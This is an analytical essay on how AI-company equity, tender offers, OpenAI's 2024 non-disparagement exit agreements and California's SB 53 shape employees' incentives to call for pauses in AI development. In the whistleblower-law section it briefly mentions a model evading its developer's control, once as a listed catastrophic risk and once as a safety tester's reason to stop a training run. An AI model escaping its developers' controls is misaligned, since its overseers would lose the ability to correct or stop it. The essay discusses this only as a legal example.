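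Altman's public reason for waiting was safety work, but OpenAI's business has also weakened. Its annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20 percent below its internal forecast, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, a republished Wall Street Journal report. The report's sources blamed much of the shortfall on a poor reception for its latest model, GPT-6.2. In September OpenAI hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It was later seeking up to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, and the round was still open at the start of December, according to finanzen.at's *OpenAI-IPO auf wackligem Fundament* (2026), which cites the Financial Times.

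Even the lower figure is 47 percent above the price at which staff sold shares in August. But until OpenAI goes public, staff can turn that gain into cash only through another tender offer.

### How selling changes an employee's interest in a pause

Tender offers tie staff to continued growth because employees who keep their equity gain if the next price is higher. An OpenAI employee who kept $1 million of units at the SoftBank price in 2024 would have had about $5.4 million at the August 2026 price, before dilution. Buyers paid those prices because they expected stronger models and more revenue. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan to use AI to speed up AI development, with a warning that the business will lose to rivals if it doesn't. If investors share that view, a long unilateral pause would remove much of what they are paying for.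 OpenAI's target valuation fell after a disappointing model, which shows that the next price can drop quickly even without a long pause.

Selling shares for cash reduces an employee's exposure to a fall in the share price and makes it easier to resign. Ben, the hypothetical employee with $3 million in vested stock units, would lose $1.2 million if the share price fell by 40 percent. If he had sold $2 million of them in an earlier tender offer, the same fall would cost him $400,000, and he would have $2 million, before tax, to live on if he resigned in protest. However, a tender offer would not reduce his exposure through unvested equity. Nor do tender offers help recent recruits. Anthropic's one-year service minimum excluded most of its current employees from the April sale.

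The evidence for the tie to growth is the stronger of the two. Anthropic's staff passed up cash in April, most probably because they expected a higher price, and by November they had more than tripled their money. Employees learn from gains like this that selling early means giving up money, so they may keep more equity than is prudent, which leaves them more exposed to a pause. Others do take the money. About 75 people sold the $30 million maximum at OpenAI in October 2025, though they may still hold large stakes, since the cap limits only those who own at least that much.

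There is little evidence that cash from selling shares frees people to leave or dissent. Calcalist mentions a wave of senior departures from OpenAI around the time of the August sale but does not claim a connection. The most recent to leave, AI ethics lead Chloé Bakalar, had been there less than a year. She could not have sold any shares under the two-year rule OpenAI used in 2024, so the sale is unlikely to explain her departure. Testing the idea properly would require comparing how often sellers and non-sellers later resigned or criticised the company, but nobody outside the companies has the list of sellers.

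Anthropic's leaders seem to believe that wealth changes how staff behave. Fore (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* that Amodei worried about keeping employees who are committed to the mission. Interviewers at Anthropic reportedly ask candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock fell to zero. One candidate wrote anonymously that he had honestly answered that he would not be happy. Candidates answer before they own any shares, however, and may feel differently with several million dollars at stake.

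Cash also lets staff who oppose a pause leave more easily. An engineer with $10 million in the bank can resign because her company is training a dangerous model, or because it has paused development and she would rather work for a rival that has not. Selling equity therefore makes it easier for people to act on the views they already hold. It does less to correct a biased view, especially in someone who sells a little equity and keeps the rest.

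An employee who leaves an AI company keeps a financial interest in it through any shares she hasn't sold. If the company is still private, she can sell those shares only if it admits her to the next tender offer. Until June 2024, OpenAI's rules gave former staff less access to tender offers than current employees.

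## OpenAI's 2024 exit agreements: vested equity and the duty not to criticise

Until May 2024, OpenAI told departing employees that they could lose equity they had already earned unless they signed a secret agreement not to criticise the company. The agreement became public after a researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign and the journalist Kelsey Piper described the documents in two reports for the news site Vox.

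### What departing staff received

When an employee resigned, OpenAI sent her a standard letter confirming her last day. In it, OpenAI (2024) wrote that her profit participation units, which it used to pay staff at the time, would stop vesting on that day. The company also wrote that she had to sign a release of claims, a promise not to sue over past events, within 60 days to keep any units that had already vested. Employers often ask for such a release when they pay severance.

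The release that OpenAI then sent contained much more than a promise not to sue:

- In return for signing, the employee kept her vested units. She received nothing else.
- She promised not to make disparaging or derogatory statements to anyone in a way likely to harm OpenAI's reputation. The promise had no end date and no exception for true statements, and it protected OpenAI's officers, employees and equity holders as well as the company.
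- She promised to keep the terms secret "now and forever". She could tell her lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and immediate family, but she was liable if one of them repeated the terms.
- If OpenAI proved that she had broken the agreement, it could take back the units and recover its legal costs.
- Disputes went to private arbitration, apart from requests for a court order to stop a breach.
- The release became void if she did not sign it within seven days.

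The employee kept the right to report to government agencies, take part in their investigations and obey court orders. She could therefore tell a regulator that OpenAI had broken the law, but not tell a newspaper that she thought it was training its models recklessly. Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, reported that even acknowledging the agreement was a breach. The secrecy clause in the published release covers its "terms and monetary settlement amount", so confirming that it existed might have been allowed, though few people would have risked their units to find out.

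The letter gave the employee 60 days to sign, but the release expired after seven, and only OpenAI could issue another one. Piper's second report for Vox, published on 22 May, described two people who were given the seven-day limit. A company representative refused one person's request for an extra week to review the documents. The other asked for two more weeks and was told that not signing "could impact your equity". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Piper that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

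### The rules behind the threat

OpenAI's authority to take back a departing employee's units came from the contract governing Aestas, the company through which staff held them. Under the *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC*, dated 10 April 2023, a departing member who did not sign a release within 60 days lost all of her units as of the day she left. She also had to return any profits Aestas had paid her since that day.

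That rule required only a general release of claims up to the date of departure, not a promise to stay silent afterwards. But the release had to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company", and OpenAI used that wording to add the ban on criticism. An employee could have argued that she owed OpenAI only the release, and that the company had to pay separately for her silence. OpenAI withdrew the terms before any court ruled on the point.

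The contract gave OpenAI three other powers over vested units. It could cancel them if it removed a member on certain grounds, including a good-faith finding that her continued membership would be "materially adverse" to the company's interests. It could buy out a former employee at any time at the units' current value, so she would miss any later rise. It also decided who could sell in each tender offer, the only way for staff to turn units into cash.

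The contract let OpenAI cancel equity only on listed grounds, although Vox summarised the power as applying to any employee whom the company terminated. Ordinary resignation was not a listed ground, but a departing critic could reasonably fear that OpenAI would use the "materially adverse" one.

### Kokotajlo refuses to sign

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on AI governance and left in April 2024. He wrote that he had lost confidence that the company "would behave responsibly around the time of AGI", meaning AI that can do most work as well as people can. He did not sign the release.

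On LessWrong, simeon_c suggested that donors who fund AI safety work should compensate Kokotajlo, partly to encourage others to refuse to sign. Kokotajlo replied that the equity he had given up would probably have been about 85 percent of his family's net worth, and confirmed to another reader that he had given up $85 for every $15 the family had. TIME later put the equity at about $2 million. If both figures are right, the family was left with about $350,000.

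Kokotajlo said that he wanted to remain free to criticise OpenAI later, that he was not yet sure what he wanted to say, and that media attention scared him a little. The confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined still applied, so he could give his opinion of the company but could not reveal its secrets.

Kokotajlo said he did not know whether the sacrifice had been worth it. Another reader asked the forum the same question, assuming that he would otherwise have used the money altruistically. One commenter thought it was worthwhile, arguing that signing a non-disparagement agreement with a major AI company should rule a person out of leading roles in AI safety, especially in policy, and that Kokotajlo had a good chance of taking such a role. Kokotajlo went on to lead the AI Futures Project, which now argues for pausing AI development as soon as possible, a job he could hardly have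 done if he had signed OpenAI's release. Another commenter thought donors should pay for a lawsuit against OpenAI instead, because a court ruling would protect every former employee.

Piper reported on 17 May that Kokotajlo had to surrender the equity, while OpenAI says it has never cancelled anyone's vested units. Both can be true, because Kokotajlo's 60 days had not run out when OpenAI promised on 23 May not to cancel vested units, whether or not their holders had signed. He gave up the money in the sense that he expected to lose it, but he probably kept the units.

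### Altman's denial and Kwon's explanation

OpenAI's spokesperson responded to Piper's first report by saying the company had never cancelled vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Piper's sources said this was a change of policy as they understood it. When asked whether the policy had changed, the spokesperson said the statement "reflects reality".

Altman posted an apology on 18 May. He acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, and repeated that OpenAI had never used it. He added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have".

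Four days later, Piper published the Aestas contract. All three signatures on it were Altman's, because he signed for the company that managed Aestas and on behalf of its members. He had therefore approved the rule thirteen months before he said he was unaware of it. This doesn't prove that he knew about the rule, since a chief executive can sign a long contract without reading every section. Piper asked OpenAI how the clauses had got into the contract without his knowledge, and it did not answer directly.

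Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, gave staff a fuller explanation, writing that the provision had been in place since 2019, that the team had noticed it about a month earlier, and that he was to blame for its lasting so long. Kwon's account is harder to reconcile with the documents than Altman's. As general counsel, Kwon had signed the exit letter, which stated the 60-day rule in one plain sentence. The release carried the name of Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer.

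Altman and other executives answered questions about the contract at a staff meeting on the day of Piper's second report, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). The next day, in a memo to former employees seen by CNBC, OpenAI said it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not they had signed the contract. The company also removed the ban on criticism from its standard exit documents and released former staff from it, except where it bound both sides.

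A promise is mutual when the company has also agreed not to criticise the employee. Senior employees are the most likely to have negotiated such terms, so the exception for mutual promises may have left some of the best-informed former staff still bound. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered a majority of past employees, but not all. Altman said in August that OpenAI had also voided the provisions that allowed it to cancel vested equity.

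### How the pressure worked without any cancellation

No one has produced a case in which OpenAI cancelled a former employee's vested units, but the threat alone was enough to get signatures. Suppose an employee has $2 million in vested units and thinks there is only a 10 percent chance that OpenAI would cancel them if she refused to sign. Refusing then costs her $200,000 on average, while signing takes away only her freedom to criticise the company, which she may not expect to use. OpenAI spent nothing to get her signature, since it was offering her only what she had already earned. To get the same promise with severance pay, it would have had to offer each person enough to make signing worthwhile.

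OpenAI could take back a signer's units after a breach, so the amount a signer risked by criticising the company rose with the units' value. Units worth $1 million at the valuation of about $80 billion in early 2024 would have been worth around $10 million at the August 2026 price, before dilution. Had the terms stayed in force, a former employee who came to favour a pause in 2026 would have risked about ten times as much as in early 2024 by saying that OpenAI was moving too fast.

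When one former employee declined to sign and hired a lawyer, OpenAI stopped saying that it could cancel his equity. Instead, it told him that without a signature he would not be eligible for future tender offers, so he would keep his units but be unable to sell them. Altman could still truthfully say that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity.

When Vox asked about this tactic, OpenAI replied that former employees had always been able to sell at the same price as everyone else, and that it did not expect this to change. The reply covered the price but not how much each person could sell. In the SoftBank sale that December, former staff got the same price, but OpenAI let current staff sell first.

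Secrecy kept the arrangement going. Departing employees had a week to decide whether to sign, and they could not learn from former colleagues what those colleagues had signed or whether anyone had refused without penalty. Secrecy also misled outsiders, because a former researcher who praised OpenAI or kept quiet about it seemed to have no complaints. Some stayed silent for other reasons, such as ordinary confidentiality duties, loyalty to colleagues or a real lack of complaints, but outsiders could not tell them apart from those who had signed a promise not to criticise the company.

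In *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, forum users tried to get round the secrecy with canaries, which are public statements that a person is free of any secret agreement. A person who later signs one takes the statement down, so readers can infer from its disappearance that she signed. Three people were removed from the post's list of former staff after they reported that they had never signed, and a fourth after she said that OpenAI had recently released her. Another person explained that he had left before his vesting cliff and had never owned any vested equity, so OpenAI had nothing to threaten him with.

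### The right-to-warn letter and the complaint to the SEC

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous, twelve days after the company had apologised. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

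The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower law protects people who report illegal acts, while many risks from AI involve conduct that no law yet forbids. They asked companies for four commitments:

- not to prohibit criticism about risks, or punish it "by hindering any vested economic benefit";
- to provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
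- to let staff raise such concerns in public, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The first request covers hindering a vested benefit as well as cancelling it, so it would apply to a company that excludes a critic from a tender offer. The fourth request is the hardest for a company to accept, because it would let employees judge when the other channels had failed. The signatories limited it by accepting that staff should first use an anonymous channel once an adequate one exists.

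ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reported on a letter dated 1 July to the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The letter was written on behalf of one or more anonymous whistleblowers, who had filed a formal complaint that OpenAI illegally restricted staff from speaking about AI risks. SEC rules forbid companies to impede anyone from reporting possible securities violations to the agency, including through confidentiality agreements.

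The exit release only partly supports the complaint. The release allowed staff to contact any agency, but made them waive any money "from OpenAI" for taking part in an investigation. The SEC pays rewards to whistleblowers and has fined companies that made employees give up these rewards. OpenAI could answer that the rewards come from a government fund, so the waiver didn't cover them. The complaint also covered OpenAI's other staff agreements, which may have been stricter.

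Grassley (2024), a Republican senator, wrote to Altman on 1 August to ask whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms and how many employees had sought the company's permission to speak to federal authorities. His staff had already asked for records twice in July. Warren and Trahan (2024), both Democrats in Congress, criticised the same clauses in a separate letter.

### Anthropic's severance agreements

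Anthropic had also put non-disparagement terms in some of its severance agreements, as its co-founder Sam McCandlish confirmed on LessWrong in July 2024. He said Anthropic had never tied the terms to vested equity, had been removing them since 1 June, and would not enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns. He also said people who had signed were free to say so, and regretted that some agreements had been unclear on this.

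Neel Nanda, who had left Anthropic for DeepMind and signed the right-to-warn letter, replied that his own agreement had explicitly forbidden him to discuss its existence, and that Anthropic had since released him from it. He added that McCandlish might not have known about the agreement.

Both companies obtained secret promises not to criticise them, but refusing could cost a departing employee much more at OpenAI. Someone who turned down Anthropic's severance offer lost the severance and kept all her vested equity, while someone who refused to sign OpenAI's release risked losing equity earned over years. Anthropic's terms could still mislead outsiders in the same way, since nobody could tell which of its former staff had been paid to stay quiet.

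### The 2025 court brief

In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. They argued that OpenAI would betray its mission if its nonprofit gave up control of the business. Four of them, Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton, William Saunders and Carroll Wainwright, had signed the right-to-warn letter. In a supporting declaration, Todor Markov, who had moved to Anthropic, accused Altman of lying to staff about how much he had known about the exit agreements.

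The brief, a voluntary court filing that criticised OpenAI, would probably have broken the old release, so it is some evidence that withdrawing the terms let people speak. Any signatories who still held units were opposing a restructuring that might raise the value of their equity, since OpenAI wanted it in order to attract investors. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had the legal power to block the restructuring. The brief therefore had at most a minor influence on the decision.

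### Whistleblower law now in force

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars developers of the most capable models from using a rule or contract to stop certain employees from reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. It also protects reports that a developer has broken the act. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of a listed kind, such as a model evading its developer's control.

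The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and only reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or people inside the company with power over the employee or the problem. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her punishment, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have treated her the same way without the report.

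If a safety tester believes that a training run should stop because the model has tried to escape its controls, SB 53 probably protects her if she tells the attorney general, but it does not if she tells a journalist or posts that her employer is reckless. These provisions do not cover an engineer on the same run whose job is to make training faster, although an older California law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law.

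Other rules limit exit agreements directly. Under a California law in force since 2022, a separation agreement cannot stop people from discussing unlawful acts at work, and the employer must allow at least five business days to consult a lawyer. OpenAI's seven-day deadline would normally have met that minimum. The National Labor Relations Board ruled in 2023 that employers may not offer employees severance agreements with broad bans on criticism, but the ruling does not cover managers and supervisors. The board often reverses such rulings when its membership changes. In the European Union, general whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

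### What a company could still do

An AI company can still sue or dismiss an employee for giving its unpublished test results to a newspaper, because confidentiality agreements remain enforceable outside protected whistleblowing channels. A researcher may therefore be free to say that training should stop but not to reveal the evidence that convinced her.

A company can also pay departing employees new money for their silence, at least if they are managers. A severance payment in return for a promise not to criticise lawful conduct is probably legal in California if the agreement contains the required exceptions. Such a promise would cover most arguments for a pause, since training a dangerous model is usually lawful.

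Employees can also lose their unvested equity if they are dismissed, and an American company can usually dismiss staff without giving a reason, though not in retaliation for a protected report. In *OpenAI #8*, Zvi recounts the claim of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI fired in 2024, that the company looked for a reason to dismiss him after he sent its board a memo about weak security. OpenAI said it fired him for leaking information. Even if Aschenbrenner is right, it is hard for an employee to prove such a motive.

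The law also doesn't require a private company to hold tender offers or invite former staff to join them. OpenAI has said it will not cancel vested equity, but by the time of Piper's second report it had not promised to let its critics take part in every future sale. A company loses the power to exclude former staff from selling when it goes public, as Anthropic has, but OpenAI still has that power.

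It is less clear whether a company could again make vested equity depend on a promise not to criticise it. California forbids employers to demand a release in exchange for wages already due, but courts have not always treated equity as wages. SB 53 would void such a promise only where it blocked a protected report. Former employees who made other criticisms would have to rely on older contract and labour law, and on companies' wish to avoid the embarrassment that OpenAI suffered in 2024.

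## What a pause would do to the value of a stake

If a pause cut an AI company's value by 30 percent, an employee with a $10 million stake would lose $3 million. Her expected loss from asking for a pause is far smaller, because the company may pause without her request or continue despite it. The more influence she has over the decision, the larger that expected loss is.

### The cost of speaking up

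Let V be the value of a holder's stake and f the fraction by which a pause would lower the company's value. A pause costs the holder V × f. If speaking up raises the probability of a pause by Δp, its expected financial cost is

V × f × Δp

Suppose the employee with the $10 million stake signs an open letter, and her signature raises the chance of a pause by 0.1 percentage points, say from 5 percent to 5.1 percent. If a pause would cut the value of her stake by 30 percent, signing has an expected cost to her of $10,000,000 × 0.3 × 0.001, or $3,000. The 30 percent is a round figure for a serious pause, and nobody has measured it.

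Even 0.1 points is a high estimate for one name among many. More than 1,000 employees signed the July petition for a way to slow development. If the petition raised the chance of a pause by 10 points and each name counted equally, each signatory added 0.01 points, at a cost of $300. If every signatory held $10 million, the whole petition would cost each of them $300,000 on average, and each would bear nearly all of that loss whether or not she signed. Her stake therefore gives her almost no reason to withhold her own name, but a good reason to hope that the others withhold theirs.

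The sum changes for people with more influence.

| Person | Stake | Change in the chance of a pause | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatory of an open letter | $10 million | 0.1 points | $3,000 |
| Lead risk evaluator | $10 million | 40 points | $1.2 million |
| Chief executive and co-founder | $21 billion | 50 points | $3.2 billion |

The evaluator in this example tests models for dangerous abilities. Her company would pause with a probability of 10 percent if she passed the model and 50 percent if she failed it. The chief executive's stake is the average for Anthropic's seven co-founders, whose combined shares The Korea Times valued at nearly $150 billion at the offer price. The 50 points are a guess at how much he could change the probability of a pause, given that he can order one but needs the board's support. Anthropic's co-founders have unusual power to order a pause. According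 to Anthropic's prospectus, a company they own holds 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters that go to stockholders, although a trust without a financial stake elects most of the board.

A larger expected loss does not by itself make the evaluator less willing to speak. Her influence increases the good she can do and the money she can lose in the same proportion, so if she cares only about those two things, it doesn't affect her decision. Drake Thomas, a safety employee at Anthropic, wrote in September that he would "burn my equity to the ground in a heartbeat" for a 1 percent higher chance of surviving, according to Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*. Someone who would give up a whole stake for one percentage point should accept a 30 percent loss for 0.3 points, whether he is one of a thousand signatories or the decision-maker.

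Influence matters because some of people's motives do not grow with it. Signing a letter lets an employee act on her conscience, whatever the letter achieves. If that is worth $50,000 to her, it easily outweighs a $3,000 loss but falls far short of a $1.2 million one. A private stake therefore hardly deters an ordinary signatory, but it may deter someone with decisive influence unless she values the outcome very highly.

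The very rich may be less deterred from supporting a pause than the size of their losses suggests. A founder whose stake falls from $21 billion to $15 billion can still buy almost anything he could before, though he may mind losing influence. An evaluator whose $10 million stake is most of her wealth may feel a $3 million loss more.

The formula also includes only the fall in the share price. An employee who speaks up may lose her job and her unvested equity. If $6 million of her $10 million has not vested, and speaking up adds one percentage point to her chance of dismissal, her expected loss from that risk is $60,000, twenty times the $3,000. For most staff, fear of dismissal should be a much stronger reason for silence than the prospect of a pause.

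Shares can bias even employees who have no influence over a pause. An engineer with $3 million at stake may hope that there will be no pause, and that hope can affect how she reads a test result even if nobody asks her opinion. Being wrong has little consequence for her, since her opinion alone rarely decides anything. But a company's view of its own risks comes from hundreds of such judgments, and most of the people who make them also hold its shares.

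All these sums assume that the shares would keep their value without a pause, which they would not if AI caused a catastrophe.

### Four kinds of pause and what each might cost

Investors pay for the money they expect a company to earn later, and they pay less the longer they must wait. If a pause only postponed all of a company's earnings by t years, and investors wanted a yearly return of r, the company's value would fall by

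1 − (1 + r)^(−t)

With r at 12 percent, a reasonable return to expect from a risky company, a postponement reduces the value of a stake by 1.3 percent if it lasts six weeks, 3.7 percent for four months, 10.7 percent for one year and 20.3 percent for two years. These losses come from lost time alone and assume that no rival gains during the wait. They are too high for a company that keeps selling its current models, as Anthropic has. Rojas (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the winter delay affects an unreleased generation and leaves the current products on sale.

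A company that pauses while its rivals carry on also loses customers. If a one-year unilateral pause reduces its later sales by a quarter to a half, its value falls by 33 to 55 percent.

| Pause | Fall in value | Loss on a $10 million stake |
|---|---|---|
| Training halt of six weeks | about 1 percent | $130,000 |
| Release delay of four months | up to 4 percent | up to $370,000 |
| Coordinated slowdown that postpones progress by one to two years | 11 to 20 percent | $1.1 million to $2 million |
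| Unilateral pause of one year | 33 to 55 percent | $3.3 million to $5.5 million |

These percentages come from the formula and the guess about lost sales, not from market data. The last row depends mostly on that guess, and some evidence suggests it is not too high. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old. It also cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute, that open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by about four months. If that gap held, free alternatives would overtake the products of a company that paused for a year well before the year ended.

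However, the 80 percent figure is evidence about a unilateral pause, not a coordinated one. Customers buy the newest model because one is available, and if no company released anything new, most of them would presumably keep using the models they had.

Fixed costs make every kind of long pause worse for shareholders. Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, and it must pay this however its business does. Yeni Şafak puts the total at nearly twice that when cancellable and planned contracts are included. If a company's future income, before it pays for chips, is worth $2 trillion today and it owes $500 billion in rent, its shares are worth $1.5 trillion. A pause that lowers the value of that income by 20 percent, or $400 billion, lowers the value of the shares by 27 percent, because the rent stays the same. The company could reduce the loss by renting out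 the idle chips or using them to serve customers.

Progress has also been getting faster, so each week of a pause now gives up more of it. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities, estimated from Anthropic's internal data that the company was improving its models at certain well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week pause now gives up about as much progress as a twelve-week pause would have in 2025.

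### Would a coordinated slowdown protect the leaders?

After Amodei's September essay, some commentators argued that the leading companies would profit from the slowdown they were asking for. *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026), EconoTimes' republication of an article from The Conversation, gives several reasons. A voluntary slowdown could put off harsher laws, such as Senator Bernie Sanders' proposed ban on artificial superintelligence. Expensive safety standards and limits on chip exports could keep smaller competitors from catching up, especially Chinese ones such as DeepSeek. The companies could concentrate on earning back what their existing models cost. And if progress were about to stall anyway, a safety pause would be a convenient public explanation.

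A pause might also ease the price war. OpenAI cut its prices fivefold in July, and Anthropic cut the price of its Claude Opus models by 20 percent in September. Yeni Şafak cites Morningstar data showing that the price of processing text with AI has fallen 97 percent since the end of 2024. Companies that released new models less often would have less reason to undercut each other, although they would still compete for the same customers.

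The weak point in this argument is that some competitors may not join. If only the leaders slowed down, developers of open models would close a four-month gap quickly, and the leaders' shareholders would be worse off. Amodei's plan would address this by limiting chip exports to companies and countries that stay out, so a slowdown protects incumbents only to the extent that such limits work. Business Standard reports that Altman also told staff in September that some labs might not agree to slow down.

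The share price counts against the incumbent argument, because most of it reflects expected growth. At the offer price Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, including staff options and stock units. That is more than 18 times its annualised revenue, which was $81 billion at the end of October, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*. Goldman Sachs, one of the banks that sold the shares, does not expect the company to have a full year of positive free cash flow (the money left after running costs and investment) until 2030. If sales froze at $81 billion, the company kept a quarter of them as profit, and investors paid 20 times that profit, it would be worth about $405 billion, 73 percent less than at the offer price.

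Sales would continue during a slowdown, since many firms have barely begun to use existing models, but a whole network of companies would be hit at once. Google and Amazon, for example, are Anthropic's shareholders, suppliers and resellers. The International Monetary Fund fears a "triple whammy" if AI earns less than expected: share prices fall, debts become harder to repay, and revenue that companies have promised one another never arrives. The IMF was writing about disappointing profits, which a long slowdown could cause. A slowdown would also affect employees with stakes outside the AI companies, including DeepMind researchers who hold Alphabet shares.

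Both arguments can be right, because one is about a company's share of the market and the other is about the market's total value. If a slowdown made the market worth 20 percent less, a company with 40 percent of it would have to raise its share to 50 percent to break even. Shutting out a few small rivals would not raise its share that much. A leading company's shareholders would probably lose from a long coordinated slowdown, though much less than if the company paused alone.

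The companies' conduct fits this ranking of costs. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February partly because, one executive said, unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). The commentator thezvi concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would do nothing alone to slow itself except admit outside evaluators. A month later, Anthropic confirmed a unilateral delay of at least six weeks. So it has accepted a short pause alone but wants other companies to join any longer one. However, concern for safety alone could lead to the same position.

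### Valuations during the 2026 pauses

The table sets the main pauses of 2026 beside the valuations and revenue that companies and journalists reported around the same time.

| Date in 2026 | Pause | Valuation or revenue |
|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic withholds Mythos | $380 billion in February; offers above $800 billion in April |
| August | OpenAI stops some reinforcement learning for two weeks | $852 billion in the staff share sale |
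| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI stops training its most capable models | OpenAI seeks at least $1.4 trillion |
| 28 September | OpenAI halts the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra | Annualised revenue about $50 billion, and still there two months later |
| 26 October | Anthropic discloses a pretraining delay of more than a month | About $1.5 trillion, down from $2 trillion in mid-August |
| 30 November | Anthropic confirms that pretraining will wait until January | Shares close up 15.9 percent |

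Anthropic's revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second, according to *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), a German stock-market page. The company was withholding its strongest model, Mythos, for most of that time. Growth slowed to about 45 percent in the third quarter, after the model's release. Nobody knows how much more Anthropic would have sold if it had released Mythos earlier, but the delay did not stop the business from growing or deter investors.

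OpenAI's figures are less informative. Its August share sale used a price from March, so it doesn't reflect the pause. The company had a target valuation of $1.4 trillion, 64 percent above the March valuation, in a month when it stopped training its best models and shelved one. But that was OpenAI's own target, not a price, and the company later lowered it.

OpenAI's revenue stopped growing at about the time it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists that decision among the year's safety events and reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised the concerns behind it. If the model would have sold well, shelving it was expensive. But the poor reception of GPT-6.2, which OpenAI did release, reportedly explains much of the company's shortfall against its forecast. The pause may also have cost OpenAI little because its business was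 already weakening. Hindustan Times mentions sceptics who think OpenAI and Anthropic put off going public for financial rather than safety reasons.

Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* that even more researchers would have left OpenAI without the August pause. If he is right, a pause can protect a company's value by keeping the people who create it.

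Anthropic's listing plans overlapped with its pauses for months. It filed confidentially on 1 June and said in mid-August that its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. On 19 September, a week after Amodei had called for the industry to slow down, The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026) reported that the company was weighing a new release before the listing to counter OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Three unnamed sources are weak evidence, but the pressure they describe is to be expected before a share sale. In late October Anthropic told investors about the pretraining delay (NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*).

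Most of the fall from $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion before the listing happened before the public learned of that delay from the prospectus, so the delay is unlikely to be the main cause. Yeni Şafak attributes the fall to slowing growth and to the fear that AI models are becoming interchangeable. Three weeks after the disclosure, Anthropic sold its shares at a price above the range it had set.

On 30 November the shares rose from $91.88 to $106.45, which added about $190 billion to Anthropic's value. An employee with 10,000 shares gained $145,700 on the day her chief executive confirmed a pause. The rise is not good evidence that investors like pauses, because *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* lists three other causes. Global MSCI share indices added the company that day, which obliges funds that track them to buy it; investors expected an announcement about encryption; and there was speculation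 that November's revenue had beaten forecasts. The formula gives a cost of 1.3 percent for six weeks, or $1.19 a share, which is too small to detect in a day's movement of $14.57.

Investors had also known about a delay for a month. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to pace training for "as long as is necessary" (Hindustan Times), so buyers had some reason to expect more delays. A share price that already allows for a pause falls less when the pause comes. Suppose a company would be worth $100 a share without a pause and $70 with one, and investors think the two equally likely. The shares would trade at $85 and fall 18 percent, to $70, on news of a pause. Holders would still have 30 percent less than they would have had without one.

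### Why a pause of weeks says little about a pause of a year

A unilateral pause probably reduces the value of a stake slowly at first and then steeply. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* repeats Amodei's estimates that the leading American companies are a few months apart and that Chinese models are six to 12 months behind. On those estimates, a company that stops for six weeks loses part of its lead over its nearest rival. One that stops for a year falls behind all its American rivals, and Chinese developers probably catch up with or pass it. The six-week case does not show how customers would respond to a company falling that far behind.

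The 2026 pauses were also partial. Axios wrote that neither company was "stopping" under the August measures, and research went on during Anthropic's winter delay. Customers will notice the delay only in 2027, when the next model arrives later than it otherwise would have. The November share price therefore reflects investors' guess about the cost, because the sales that would test that guess have not happened yet.

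Some of what the companies did during these pauses benefited shareholders. Anthropic said it delayed partly to protect its model weights and intellectual property from theft, and by the end of November it had fixed more than 18,000 security flaws. A thief who copied the weights would have the company's main product without paying to develop it. An owner might well accept a few weeks' delay to prevent that, but the same reasoning does not justify a year's delay once the company has repaired its security.

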